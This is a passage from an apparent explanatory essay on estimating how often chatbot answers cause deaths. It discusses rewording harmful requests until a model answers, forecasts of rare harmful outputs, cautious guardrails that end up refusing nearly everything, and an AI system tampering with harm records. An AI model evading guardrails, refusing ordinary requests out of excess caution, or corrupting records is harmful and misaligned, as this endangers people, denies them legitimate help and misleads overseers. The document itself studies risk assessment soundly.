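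The estimates also depend heavily on wording. For each of 309 harmful requests, the researchers had another model write 25 versions with the same meaning. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The model Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of answering it harmfully, but a 1.5 × 10⁻³ chance for one of the rewordings, which is 300 million times higher. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the risk of letting the public ask the question.

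To get from single questions to a deployment, the researchers estimated the risk for many questions and calculated the chance that the worst of *n* new ones would exceed a chosen level:

chance that at least one exceeds the level = 1 − (share of questions at or below the level)ⁿ

If 1% of the questions in the test exceed the level, the chance that at least one of 300 new questions does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. The researchers put 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and found that it reliably predicted the worst risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy check, since the split was random and most requests probably had versions in both groups. The formula fails for kinds of question too rare to appear in the test. A set of about 2,300 questions may well contain none of a kind that makes up one in 10,000. The formula would then predict no risk from that kind, although users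 would ask it 100 million times in a trillion questions.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict risks too rare to appear in their tests. They measure the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response to each question, then track how the highest probability rises as they add questions. They found that the logarithm of this highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of questions.

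Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest probability of a harmful answer is e⁻²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻⁹) among 100 questions and e⁻¹⁶ (10⁻⁷) among 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a fifth with each tenfold increase in questions, the highest probability is e⁻¹²·⁸ (3 × 10⁻⁶) among 10,000 questions and e⁻¹⁰·² (4 × 10⁻⁵) among 100,000. The company could then forecast the danger at the larger scale even though its test produced no harmful answers.

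Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 questions for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the risk from the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

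A fiftyfold error is nearly as large as the hundredfold gap between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many questions as the test, while going from 100,000 test questions to a trillion answers would require a forecast for 10 million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to hold for billions of questions, but they didn't have the resources to check. They also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which may not be true of people who reword a question until the model answers it.

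### From harmful outputs to deaths

Both methods measure how often a model produces a harmful output, and most harmful outputs kill nobody. To estimate deaths, a company would need two more quantities:

expected deaths = probability of a harmful output × probability that somebody acts on it × deaths caused when they do

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a question about poisons one time in 10,000, one recipient in 1,000 acts on it, and one attempt in 50 kills a person who would otherwise have lived. That gives 2 × 10⁻⁹ expected deaths per question, below the limit of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. But researchers can't sample users' behaviour as they can sample a model's answers. If one recipient in 100 acts on the answer, the estimate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁸, and if one in 10,000 does, it falls to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the company knew the model's error rate exactly, it might still not know whether the question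 was above or below the limit.

The guardrail also has a different task from these tests, because it already has the answer and needs only the last two quantities. Tests of outputs are more useful for checking how often the model and guardrail together let a harmful answer through, which would help a company decide whether to release the model.

### The most cautious plausible theory

The Predictor could still estimate the deaths by reasoning from what it has learned about poisons and people. Its estimate would then depend on which theories of the world it considers plausible. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The committee can average its members' estimates of harm, weighting each by how plausible the member's theory is, or it can adopt the highest estimate from any plausible member. The highest estimate is at least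 as high as the correct one if the correct theory is among the plausible ones.

Take a question for which the Predictor is almost certain that the answer is safe. Its main theory gives the answer a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of killing someone. Another theory, to which it assigns a probability of one in a million, gives the answer a 1% chance. The average estimate is

1 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.000001 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁸

The unlikely theory contributes 99% of the total estimated probability of harm, which is already above the limit of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The cautious estimate could be 1%, a million times higher.

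Whether it is 1% depends on how the system decides which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues give two rules. One multiplies each theory's probability by its estimate of harm and adopts the theory with the highest product. Here the products are 10⁻¹⁰ for the main theory and 10⁻⁸ for the unlikely one, so the system adopts the unlikely theory and its 1% estimate. They prove that this method eventually never underestimates the true risk if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, a condition they regard as unrealistic.

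The other rule doesn't need independent observations. The system ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The true theory is very likely to be kept if this fraction is less than the product of the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and the probability that the Predictor gave the true theory at the start. If the true theory is kept, the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least the true risk.

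Suppose the true theory started with a probability of one in 1,000. A guarantee that fails at most 5% of the time then requires the fraction to be below 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the system can ignore the one-in-a-million theory. But a 5% chance of failure is far larger than a limit of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. Reducing that chance to 0.1% requires the fraction to be below one in a million, so the system keeps the unlikely theory and the cautious estimate rises to 1%.

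The table gives the result for this question with three of the cutoffs calculated earlier.

| Cutoff | Average estimate (10⁻⁸) | Cautious estimate (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, the average allowed for everyone alive | Withhold | Withhold |
| 10⁻⁶, the most one person may bear | Release | Withhold |
| 1.7 × 10⁻³, with few risky answers | Release | Withhold |

If most questions have some theory like this, a system that uses the average refuses nearly everything at the lowest cutoff, and one that uses the cautious estimate refuses nearly everything at all three cutoffs. The same thing happened in the 2024 simulation when the guardrail admitted many theories.

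Past experience can rule out many alarming theories. If 10 million people have followed the same recipe and nobody has died, a theory that it kills 1% of them is practically impossible. Everyday questions should therefore be wrongly refused less often than unusual ones. But some theories predict harm only in the case at hand, such as a theory that a cleaning method is deadly only with a newly sold brand of oven. Past experience with other ovens can't rule that out. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple theories that wrongly treat harmless actions as harmful may remain even with unlimited data.

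The low cutoff also requires the Predictor to assign probabilities to theories very precisely. To keep the average below 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, it would have to give all the theories that predict a 1% chance of death a combined probability of less than one in 1.2 million. Giving strange theories slightly too much probability would lead it to refuse harmless questions, and giving them slightly too little would let dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues don't yet know how to correct for such errors in a trained model.

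### Safety margins and classes of question

Engineers often add a margin for uncertainty. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of fifty, a company could divide its cutoff by fifty, from 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This would protect against moderate errors but cause many more refusals. It would also make the cutoff harder to check, since the rule of three would then require 18 billion answers. Like any lower cutoff, it wouldn't help with answers that the Predictor misjudges completely.

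Littlewood and Strigini explain why margins work better for bridges than for software. An engineer can build a bridge to carry more than its expected load, because a bridge that survives a heavy load will normally survive a lighter one. Software has no such scale of stress, so a program can handle a million difficult inputs and still fail on an ordinary one. The 300-million-fold effect of rewording a request suggests that language models are more like software in this respect.

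A company could instead estimate risk for whole classes of question, such as drug doses, home repairs and mountain routes. Investigators could follow a sample of answers from each class. To check that a class has a risk below 10⁻⁵ per answer, 300,000 answers without a death would be enough. The company could place each class in a tenfold band of risk, like the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, so the Predictor would no longer have to distinguish 8 × 10⁻⁹ from 9 × 10⁻⁹.

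However, a class with a low average risk can still contain a few dangerous answers. Suppose one question in a million within a class carries a risk of 10⁻³ and the rest carry none. The class average is 10⁻⁹, well within the limit, but every death comes from those few questions, and a sample of 300,000 answers would probably include none of them. The system would still need the guardrail to pick out such questions, although spotting a risk of 10⁻³ is far easier than measuring one of 10⁻⁹. It would be sensible to use classes for ordinary questions and individual estimates only for answers that might exceed the one-in-a-million limit for one person.

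Companies can also watch for warning signs that are more common than deaths. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest probability of a harmful response among the questions users actually ask, and using it to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The forecasts could adjust as users changed their questions. They would predict only outputs, so the company would also need some evidence of how often those outputs lead to harm.

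### Counting deaths afterwards

A regulator might avoid these estimates by counting the deaths at the end of the year, but the difficult part would be deciding which deaths the answers caused. If the regulator could identify those deaths, the total would be large enough to measure precisely. With 8,200 deaths expected, random variation would typically change the count by only about 90 a year.

A randomised trial could in principle check whether the answers' risk meets the yearly target without examining individual deaths. Suppose a company split 1.2 billion users into two equal groups and gave one group only harmless answers. At the yearly target of one in a million, the other group would have 600 extra deaths. But with HSE's background risk of one in 100, about 6 million people in each group would die during the year anyway, and the difference between the groups would typically vary by about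 3,500 by chance. The answers' risk would have to be roughly 12 times the target before the trial could reliably detect it.

Comparing only the relevant causes of death would work better. If accidental poisoning normally kills one user in 50,000 a year, or 12,000 people in each group, chance would change the difference between the groups by only about 150, and 600 extra poisonings would be obvious. The company would still have to match its users to death records, which raises privacy problems, and it could hardly give half of them answers it believed to be dangerous. It could instead compare regions before and after a change to the guardrail, but other things also differ between regions and change from year to year.

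The alternative is to investigate deaths one at a time. An investigator would have to learn that the person had used a chatbot, obtain the conversation, and judge whether the death would have happened without it. For someone who was already ill or suicidal, that judgement may be little better than a guess. Deaths of people who never used the chatbot would be even harder to trace, because someone else would have had the conversation.

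Missed deaths also increase the number of answers that the rule of three requires. If investigators identify only one in 20 of the deaths that answers cause, showing that the rate is below 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ takes 7.3 billion answers without an identified death instead of 370 million. If nobody knows what share they identify, a year without identified deaths sets no limit on the rate.

Incomplete records can mislead the Predictor as well as the regulator. Bengio and colleagues compare a correct theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when somebody *records* harm. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate, but once the records become inaccurate, the data favour the theory about records. If coroners never look at chat histories, a Predictor trained on their reports would learn that chatbot answers almost never kill anyone, and it would estimate *e* accordingly. Bengio and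 colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the plausible set and counting any tampering with the records as harm. This could prevent an AI system from corrupting accurate records, but it would not fix records that were incomplete from the start.

Counting deaths afterwards works worst for rare disasters. If the whole yearly allowance were taken up by the risk of an epidemic that killed 8.2 million people once in a thousand years, on average, the count would be zero in 999 years out of 1,000. For this kind of harm, a regulator would have to rely on estimates and on tests of how often the guardrail lets through dangerous answers about viruses.
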